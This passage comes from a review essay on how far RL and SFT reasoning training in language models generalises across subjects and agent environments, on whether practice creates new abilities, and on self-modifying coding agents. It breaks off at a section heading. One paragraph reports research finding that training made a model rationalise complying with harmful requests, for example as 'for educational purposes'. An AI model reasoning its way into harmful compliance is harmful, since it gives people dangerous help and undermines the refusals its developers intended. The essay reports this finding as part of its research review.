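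ACPBench also hides the difference between the methods. By the paper's formula, the SFT model with long reasoning has an index of about 86 (the published figure is 68.6), slightly higher than the RL model's. Without ACPBench, it falls to about −0.5, well below the RL model's 15. The SFT model that learned from direct replies has the highest index, 741.5, because the formula divides by its tiny gain in mathematics. On the non-reasoning tests, the RL model's index falls from 29.3 to 4.6 without CoQA, where the base model also started at 10 per cent.

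An index of 15 may be too low, since the two AIME tests also had low starting scores, which inflate the gain in mathematics. In percentage points, the RL model gained an average of 26.2 in mathematics and 9.5 in science, programming and medicine, or about 36 per cent as much. The SFT model with long reasoning gained 22.1 in mathematics and 0.9 in the other subjects. Huan and colleagues' claim that models trained by RL "generalize well across domains" is right about the direction of the effect but overstates its size. The RL model improved substantially in science and programming and a little in medicine, while its ability to follow instructions stayed about the same.

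### Why a model's own attempts might do less damage

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. They compared the probabilities that the trained and base models give to the next token, using a standard measure called KL divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the trained model's probability for a token, q is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree. On IFEval it was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model that learned from direct replies. On MATH500 it was 0.084 and 0.372.

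The reason may be that RL reinforces text the model already tends to write. Suppose a base model often opens a solution with "Let x be" and almost never with "Okay, let's see". If the teacher always uses the second opening, SFT has to make that opening likely, and the habit can spread to other kinds of writing. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked for a resignation email and told each model to repeat the request first. The RL model complied, but the SFT model opened with "Okay, so I need to write an email" and then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens.

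The measurements inside the network fit this account less well. Huan and colleagues reduced the model's internal activity to two main directions and measured how far its average position had moved. On mathematics it moved 8.5 units under RL and 19.2 under SFT with long reasoning. On the non-reasoning tests, where the SFT model did much worse, the distances were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2. The learning rate, which governs the size of each change to the weights, was also fifty times higher for SFT and may have caused some of the extra drift.

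*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 with a broader explanation. Its abstract now attributes transfer to on-policy training, meaning training on text the model writes itself, "regardless of whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning". If so, a model that learns to imitate its own correct solutions could also keep its other abilities.

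Training on a teacher's solutions can also transfer to other subjects if it continues for long enough. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the problems, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, the same pattern Huan and colleagues had found. After eight passes, it scored higher than the base model in programming (55.1 per cent, up from 37.5), science (63.3, up from 44.1) and following instructions (68.9, up from 64.2). Scores on several tests had fallen before they recovered. Huan and colleagues stopped their SFT runs after about 140 updates, compared with 640 here at the same peak learning rate, so they may have tested their models before the scores recovered.

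Longer training did not always help. A model with 1.7 billion weights gained little or nothing from the same solutions, and tended to keep writing long answers without reasoning better. When Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-weight model on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, its programming score fell from 37.5 to 20.4.

The successful training also made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues found that 67.3 per cent of responses contained reasoning that justified complying, for instance because the request was "for educational purposes", up from 6.3 per cent for the base model. The figure was 31.0 per cent after training on the same problems with the long reasoning removed. They suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles in general, including its own tendency to refuse. If so, this is also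 far transfer, though unintended.

### Law, finance and medicine

HeadQA was the only one of Huan and colleagues' tests to draw on a profession such as medicine or law. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined such subjects more closely by comparing 18 published RL models with their starting models on 16 tests in mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive reasoning (medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables). Scores rose by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects used in each model's RL training and fell by an average of 3.19 points in the others.

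A few models strongly affect these averages, but the medians, a gain of about 1.7 points and a loss of about 2.5, are in the same direction. Outside the models' own subjects, the changes ranged from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 24.3. Absolute Zero's Coder model with 7 billion weights gained 30.1 points in programming and lost 23.3 elsewhere, while the version with 14 billion weights gained about 25 points in both.

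Gains in mathematics and programming carried over to each other but rarely to other subjects. Models trained on one or both improved by 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning, since mathematics and code both proceed by definite steps in a precise notation, whereas a legal question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence.

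To isolate the effect of the subject, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 40,000 problems each. They trained one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-intensive questions. The mathematics model gained 3.13 points in its own subject and lost 1.81 points in the others. None of the three reliably improved its overall performance outside its own subject, though the mathematics model did get better at programming. The knowledge model got worse at knowledge-intensive tests and better at mathematics. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that open-ended reasoning includes the skills needed for more structured reasoning. But because the knowledge model didn't improve in its own subject, its results are weak evidence of how far the gains from successful training would spread.

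Unreadable answers may also have affected some of the knowledge scores. Fino1-8B, a model trained on finance, fell from 3.26 to 1.28 per cent on PubMedQA, a medical test whose possible answers are yes, no and maybe. Guessing would score far higher than either figure, so the drop is weak evidence about the model's medical reasoning.

Hu and colleagues' results conflict less with those of Huan and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both found transfer from mathematics to programming, and Huan and colleagues found a gain of only 2.6 points in medicine. The two studies also started with models at different stages of training. A base model can improve on many tests at once by learning to give a clear answer, but Hu and colleagues' small model had already learned to reason from a stronger teacher model's solutions, so it had less of this easy improvement left. Results also varied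 between models within their study. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on the same mathematics, gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere. *Breaking Barriers*, presented at ICLR in 2026, concludes that gains from RL "can vanish on domains with different reasoning patterns", which fits both sets of results.

### Six subjects and a box of puzzles

Training on one task does not always improve performance on another that requires similar reasoning. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation and tables. They used RL to train six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on 3,000 problems from a different subject, and a seventh copy on all 18,000. They then tested every copy on every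 subject, and repeated the experiment with a model of 32 billion weights.

The model improved at mathematics, code and science even when it had trained on something else, but it improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and tables only when it had trained on that kind of task. In the simulation tasks, the model predicts a program's output or input, as in Absolute Zero. Although this is close to programming, training on code did not help much.

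Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in its original training, so almost any kind of practice could bring those abilities out, while less familiar subjects required new skills. This is an inference, because the developers of Qwen have not published its training data. Cheng and colleagues also tested each model every ten training steps and kept the version with the best average across subjects, which favors versions with broad gains. Their results still show that a study can easily find wide transfer if it tests only familiar subjects. They also found that screening problems by difficulty improved scores in the subject practiced but reduced transfer to others.

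Puzzles offer a way to practise reasoning with very little subject matter. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a model of 7 billion weights only on puzzles in which the solver must satisfy a set of constraints. They then tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts. That share rose from 16 to 36 per cent in three steps:

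- SFT on a teacher's puzzle solutions added 7 points.
- RL on puzzles added 6 points.
- A bonus for correct solutions that were unlike the model's usual ones added another 7.

To see what had carried over, the researchers sorted the model's reasoning into nine kinds of step. Answers to mathematics problems contained an average of 2.8 such steps before training and 19.6 after SFT on puzzles. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* reports that checking steps rose from 0.1 to 4.0 per answer, and that steps proposing a hypothesis or reversing an earlier choice appeared in appreciable numbers for the first time. Ordinary RL then made these exploratory steps rarer, so the researchers added the bonus.

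Ren and colleagues got a similar result with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After SFT on 20,000 worked games, Qwen3-14B-Base's score rose from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent on AIME24, from 44.1 to 53.0 in science and from 37.5 to 43.8 in programming. The games involve little mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the gains probably came from learning to try an approach, check it and back up. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model whose reasoning was weaker before training, gained much less from the same games, and its AIME24 score rose only from 1.7 to 2.3. These habits seem to help only a model that already has enough knowledge to apply them to. In both experiments a stronger model wrote the solutions, so the trained model was copying a way of reasoning that had already proved useful elsewhere.

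### From one agent environment to another

Unfamiliar work poses further obstacles for an agent, because the commands it can give and the responses it gets may also change. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues trained each agent in one of five environments and then tested it in all five. The environments were WebShop, an online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game; ALFWorld, a simulated household; and BabyAI, a grid world. The table gives the scores for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

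| Practised in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

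The agents gained about 41 points on average in the environment where they had practised and 3.44 points on average in the other four. Agents built on a model of 3 billion weights gained about 51 and 3.32 points respectively. Transfer within the same environment was much stronger. Practising only on WebShop's easy tasks raised the larger agent's score on WebShop's hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5.

A shared skill helped in some cases. The untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into WebShop's search box. After practice with the search engine, it searched for key details instead, and its WebShop score rose by 18 points. After practice in BabyAI, however, the WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's dependence on the list of available actions that BabyAI supplies at every step. But the smaller agent improved on WebShop from 15.30 to 28.36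 after the same practice, so the list cannot fully explain the drop.

Agents could learn several environments in turn without losing much skill in the earlier ones. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained only there, and its WebShop score fell from 86.50 to 86.32. Agents trained in all five environments one after another did about as well as an agent trained on a mixture of them.

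### The case for more varied environments

If practice mostly improves an agent's performance under the rules it practised with, one remedy is to practise under many different rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues for this and distinguishes three ways to give an agent more experience. Trajectory scaling collects more or better attempts at the same tasks. Task scaling adds new goals under the same rules. Environment scaling changes the rules, meaning the available actions, their effects, what the agent can observe or the feedback it gets. For an agent that books flights, another attempt at booking a trip to Rome is a new trajectory, and a trip to Oslo is a new task. A booking system that uses typed commands instead of buttons is a new environment.

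A rewritten program does not count as a new environment if the agent could never notice the difference. The paper makes this precise with a distance between environments E and E′:

d(E, E′) = sup D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′)).

Here z is the record of everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps, π is a way of acting, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. The supremum, "sup", is the largest difference across all ways of acting. If it is zero, the two environments are the same for the agent's purposes.

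This is an argument for a research program, not an experiment, but Xi and colleagues' results offer it some support. Practice in WebShop alone raised the larger agent's score in TextCraft, which it had never seen, by 7 points. Adding practice in a second environment other than TextCraft brought the gain to at least 10 points in each of the three cases they tried. But further practice in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score of an agent that had practised in TextCraft from 38.30 to 23.0. The benefit apparently depends on which environments a developer adds, and each new one needs reliable feedback, which takes a lot of work to build.

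In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of variety by varying the harness while keeping the tasks and the amount of training fixed. Each harness had five parts, including its instructions, its tools and the way it manages context, and each part came in three versions, giving 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pairing of versions from any two parts appeared exactly twice.

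Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 21.89 per cent on new tasks in unfamiliar harnesses before training, 29.81 after RL with one harness and 39.04 after the same amount of RL with 18. The average includes tests in Claude Code, a commercial harness not used in training. On a set of professional office tasks there, training with one harness lowered the score from 6.78 to 5.79, while training with 18 raised it to 14.83. With a different RL algorithm, the advantage of training with 18 harnesses instead of one fell from about nine points to three. The agents were tested on new harnesses and somewhat different office work, so the experiment does not show whether the same method would help them move from office work to a different setting, such as a household.

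GURU's mixed training had a similar aim for single questions. In the NeurIPS version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, two models trained on all six subjects beat the best comparable open models by 7.3 and 7.8 points across 17 tests. The training had covered every subject in the tests, so the result supports training on more subjects but doesn't show that skills learned from six carry over to a seventh.

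## Whether practice creates new abilities or brings out old ones

Almost any practice improved Cheng and colleagues' models at mathematics and code, and they suspected this was because the base model already had those abilities and practice brought them out. If practice usually works this way, it makes a model more reliable without extending what it can do. Narrow tasks could then lead to general problem-solving ability only if the base model already had most of it. Researchers test this by giving a trained model and its base model many attempts at the same problems.

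### One attempt or hundreds

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In an experiment nobody knows p. Researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so pass@2 is 0.5. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

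Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each with probability 0.02 per attempt. The trained model solves one with probability 0.6 and never solves the other.

| | Average at 1 attempt | Average at 256 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Trained model | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts per problem. The trained model is still the better choice for anyone who needs a single answer, because only about five of the base model's 256 attempts at a problem are correct, and someone has to identify them. When the number of attempts, k, is large, the measure shows whether a model can reach a solution at all, not how useful the model is.

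Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, with versions that other developers had trained by RL. They used six tests, from school word problems to the AIME24 competition, and allowed 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem depending on the test. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images gave similar results.

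The trained models also solved almost nothing that the base models could not. Of AIME24's 30 problems, the base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of these.

Longer training made the trade-off worse. On held-out olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score at one attempt rose from 10.2 per cent to 25.1 after 150 training steps and 28.3 after 450, while its score at 256 attempts fell from 69.1 to 68.3 and then to 63.9. However, the evidence that RL shrinks the range of problems a model can solve is less consistent than the evidence that RL fails to widen that range. When Yue and colleagues trained this base model with six RL algorithms, three of the resulting models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256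 attempts on the same problems. On MATH500, an easier test, all six scored higher, but by no more than 1.2 points.

Learning from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. RL learns only from the model's own attempts. Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model's habits both help and hinder RL. The habits make attempts sensible enough to earn an occasional reward, but an attempt that departs far from them is usually nonsense and earns nothing, so training keeps the model close to what it already does.

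### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would give the right answer at least once on about 64 per cent of problems, so a high pass@1024 doesn't show that a model can do the mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that base models often reach right answers by wrong reasoning. They introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct.

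One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RL on 17,000 mathematics problems, and used a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights to check the reasoning several times. The base model caught up on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when only the final answer had to be correct, but the trained model kept a clear lead at every number of attempts up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be correct. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

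Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, and s the share of attempts that reason soundly. The average reward is sα + (1 − s)β, so a sound attempt beats the average by

(1 − s)(α − β).

With s = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts average 0.64 above that and flawed ones 0.16 below, so training favors sound reasoning. But training stops favoring it once every attempt at a problem gets the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, about 30 per cent of the correct answers to a typical problem of this kind still rested on flawed reasoning.

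Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base model's success on AIME, but not all of Yue and colleagues' results. Their base models also caught up on programming problems, where a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also read some of the AIME24 solutions. The base model with 7 billion weights solved seven problems, each in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. Leaving out one ambiguous case, it reasoned correctly at least once on five of the other six. The sample is small, but people checked it. Wen and colleagues relied mainly on a model to check reasoning, which they acknowledge as a limitation. That model might reject a base model's short solutions for skipping steps.

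The two papers report conflicting results on programming. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, another model trained by RL, stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of a programming test at up to 1,024 attempts. Both teams ran the programs, so wrong reasoning does not explain the conflict. The models were trained differently, and it may be that only some training methods widen the range of problems a model can solve.

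### Combining known functions

Yue and colleagues tested subjects in which the base models were already strong. RL can add little to a model that already solves 96.2 per cent of MATH500 given enough attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore invented a task and controlled which parts of it the model knew. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbors, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts each character in quotation marks, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". Applying func_16 and then func_15 turns "aab" into "«a»«b»", while the reverse order gives "«a»«a»«b»".

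Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. It worked out examples with each function's definition in view, then trained on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each name meant. In the second stage, it practised by RL on problems that combined two functions, with a reward only for the correct final string. Yuan and colleagues tested it on functions it had never combined during RL.

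The model got 64 per cent of the new two-function problems right. Its accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 30 on three functions, a depth it had not practised, and from 1 per cent to 15 on four. Training with RL on single functions gave less than 25 per cent on two functions and almost nothing beyond that. Training the model to imitate its own correct two-function solutions did no better, giving 15 per cent on two functions and at most 2.6 on three. With more attempts per problem, the lead of the model trained by RL on combinations over the starting model shrank on problems with one or two functions, as in Yue and colleagues' results, but grew on problems with three or more. On five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024.

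The skill also helped with the number game Countdown. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills for the game and gave it RL only on the string functions. Its accuracy with three numbers was 35 per cent, compared with 17 per cent without the RL and about 20 per cent after RL on single string functions. A model that had the RL but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely. This could explain why practice transferred so easily to mathematics and code in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, since a base model probably has more of the basic skills in those subjects.

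Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities. By this definition, a model that learns to combine two known functions has learned a new skill. RL gave Llama a reliable procedure for doing this, which worked on deeper problems than those it had practised. A sceptic could object that Llama had already read a great deal of code in which one function calls another, and that it could solve about 5 per cent of the three-function problems before RL. On this view, RL taught it to apply a familiar idea to unfamiliar names. But most skills consist of simpler ones, and we wouldn't say that a beginner who knows how each chess piece moves can already play well.

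### When the parts are not enough

Other experiments found that a model can have all the component skills and still fail to learn to combine them. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, first used SFT to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with 11 numbers whose names they had scrambled. They then used RL on chains of three to five problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. RL brought large gains if the SFT had included chains of two, but none if it had included only separate problems. *OMEGA* (2025) reports similar failures in mathematics. After RL, models often scored above 69 per cent on each of two skills but, in almost all cases, could not solve problems that needed both.

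Training can greatly improve performance without teaching a new method. In a second experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught some copies to work forwards from the starting number, some to work backwards from the result, and some to use either method at random. Each method suits one of two kinds of problem. After RL on longer problems, the copies that knew both methods improved from 47.0 to 95.7 per cent, mostly by learning which to use. Those that knew only the forward method went from 57.0 to 58.3 per cent. The copies that knew only the backward method improved from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent on the problems that suit it, so RL also helped copies apply a method they already knew over more steps.

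In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) reconciles these findings by asking whether a base model ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step on its own.

- If it does both, RL makes the successes more frequent, and Yue and colleagues' pattern is what one would expect.
- If it knows the steps but almost never completes a solution, RL may teach it the combination, as long as some complete solutions turn up during practice.
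- If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

The second case is delicate because RL needs some successes to reinforce. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in five attempts on average, about 83 per cent of the problems produce at least one success. If it succeeds once in 100,000, only 0.008 per cent do. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved some combinations, so RL had successes to reinforce. In Qu's experiments with three small models, RL failed to improve models that could do every step but never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations was enough to make RL work. In practice, developers therefore need to include tasks that combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also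 improves the separate skills.

How early RL begins may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes applying RL to versions of a model saved partway through its original training. Scores on school word problems rose whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 32, although 32 may be too few to show the reversal that Yue and colleagues found.

Nobody outside the developer knows what most language models were originally trained on. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements, then using RL with a reward only for the final answer. The model first became better at single replacements, then began to merge several into one valid step and reused these shortcuts on other problems. It solved held-out problems that the earlier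 version rarely solved even with many more attempts.

A similar change appeared in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. After RL, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that its starting version rarely found even in 1,024. Some shortcuts also worked on a type of problem that had never required them in training. The starting version did occasionally find the compressed solutions, but a gap this large is hard to describe as only a change in reliability.

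### Mazes that the base model never solves

If a model scores zero on a task before practice and succeeds afterwards, practice would seem to have created a new ability. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) looked for such a case using pictures of mazes in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, which appeared at the language-technology conference ACL in 2026. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, had to write the correct series of moves (up, down, left or right). It practised on mazes of up to five steps, and the researchers tested it on mazes of up to ten.

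The table gives the percentage of mazes solved. The last column is the calculated percentage for someone who knows how many moves are needed and picks each move at random.

| Steps | Starting model, 1,024 attempts | Trained model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1,024 attempts | Random moves, 1,024 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 17 | 29.9 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.6 | 100 | 63 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 41 | 22 |
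| 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 14 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that correct paths were effectively absent from the starting model and that RL created new behavior. The improvement is real, and it extends to mazes one or two steps longer than any in training. But a model can fail every attempt in a finite sample and still be capable of success. If it solves a particular maze once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 36 per cent chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. Failing every attempt on every five-step maze is much stronger evidence, because the model would have to be unlucky on all of them, but its chance of success could still be very small rather than zero.

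The starting model may have had a systematic fault, such as writing too few moves, and some of the improvement may have come from correcting it. There are only 1,024 possible series of five moves, so a model choosing moves at random would have solved most of the five-step mazes at least once. The starting model did far worse, even on four-step mazes. But the trained model learned more than how to guess, since it solved 7.6 per cent of the five-step mazes at the first attempt, compared with 0.1 per cent for random moves.

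The reward was also more generous than usual because the model earned partial credit for every correct move before its first mistake, so it could learn from attempts that never reached the goal. If only complete paths had earned a reward, RL would have had almost nothing to reinforce on the five-step mazes. The study is therefore good evidence that RL can take a model from no observed successes to frequent ones when partial progress is rewarded, but weaker evidence about RL that checks only final answers.

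Some of the skill carried over to real maps. On MapBench, where 1.0 means the shortest possible route, the average score improved from 2.29 to 1.47 on trail maps but hardly changed on city maps (1.93 to 1.91). On long questions about transit maps, accuracy rose from 6.00 to 7.47 per cent.

A more general problem with saying that an ability was "already in" a base model is that a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so in principle it can write any solution to any problem. Schmidhuber's OOPS likewise started with every instruction in its eventual Towers of Hanoi solver, but it could not solve the puzzle until it found the right program. Whether an ability is present depends on how many attempts the model gets, so Yue and colleagues' claim is best read as applying to hundreds of attempts, or about a thousand.

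### Released models and open problems

These experiments show that RL can build new combinations under favorable conditions. Whether it does so in the models that developers release is a separate matter. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the models they had started from. All the starting models already wrote out long reasoning. Yang divides the change in each model's one-attempt score into three parts:

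- finishing, which means answering before the model reaches its limit on tokens;
- reliability, which means being right once it has finished;
- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

Suppose a model finishes 60 per cent of its attempts and gets 80 per cent of those right, so it scores 48 per cent. If training raises the finishing rate to 90 per cent and changes nothing else, the score rises to 72 per cent, even though the model has learned no new mathematics.

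With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 per cent of the change. In the 16 cases where the starting model already had enough room to finish during training, reliability on physics problems rose every time, by an average of about 3 points. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of four sets of mathematics and physics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, by sampling more attempts or reading the solutions, and only five (3.5 per cent) held up as cases of reach. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, so the measure probably overstates reach. The main physics set left out problems that another model never solved, where RL might have added most, but a larger set without this filter also showed little reach.

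Much stronger systems have solved problems that nobody had solved before. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). These results show what whole systems can do, but not how much RL contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the systems with their base models, given the same tools and as many attempts.

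## An agent that rewrites its own code and its own method of improvement

In most of the experiments with language models so far, practice changed the model's weights. An agent can also improve through changes to its harness, with its weights frozen. The harness is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can rewrite it.

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, for instance to show that a new search tool will help a particular language model rather than confuse it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system changes its own code, runs the new version on programming tasks and records the score. Unlike PowerPlay, it does not check that the new version can still do everything earlier versions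 could.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A run starts with one simple coding agent, a frozen language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents with high scores and agents with few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. A fixed prompt, which the researchers wrote, asks a model to study the parent's code and the logs of its attempts, and to propose one improvement to its general coding ability.
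3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child that scores worse than its parent can therefore stay in the archive and have children of its own. The best agent in one run descended from two such children, created in rounds 4 and 56.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had built an editing tool that could show selected lines and replace a single passage, whereas the original tool showed or replaced whole files. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took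 about two weeks.

Much of the improvement remained when Zhang and colleagues swapped the model inside the harness. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the search used, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the score of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5 per cent of tasks compared with the starting agent's 20.0 per cent. These tests measured transfer only within programming.

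Practice at programming may also have made the system better at improving itself, since the agent's changes to itself are programming too. When the researchers had the starting agent make every change, progress was good at first but soon tapered off, which supports the idea. But the argument depends on the practised task and the self-modification needing the same skill. An agent that practises writing poetry may write better poems without getting better at editing code.

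### Putting the improver inside the program

Jenny Zhang, who led that work, also led the attempt to remove this dependence. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which changes the code. Both belong to one program, and the meta agent may edit any part of it, including itself. Improvements no longer come from a fixed prompt. The first meta agent gets the location of the code and of earlier test results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction that amounts to "Modify any part of the codebase".

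Suppose the task is to review scientific papers. The meta agent might give the task agent a checklist of common weaknesses, which would be an ordinary improvement. It might instead give itself a file that records which changes raised the score, which its descendants would inherit and could consult before making their own changes. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the improver I would then be part of X, the thing that changes.

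Several things remain outside the agents' control: the weights of the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. That rule gives each agent a weight of

w = 1/(1 + n) × 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))),

where α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores so far and n is the number of working children the agent has produced. The chance of selection is proportional to w. If m is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 0.5 and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to try the weaker but less explored agent.

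In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite this rule too, starting from random selection. The average test score on two tasks was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the researchers' rule, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In every run the agents came up with a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method that gives a bonus to options with few trials. This method very probably appeared in the language model's original training data, so the agents were applying a known idea to their own search rather than inventing one.

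### Results over five runs

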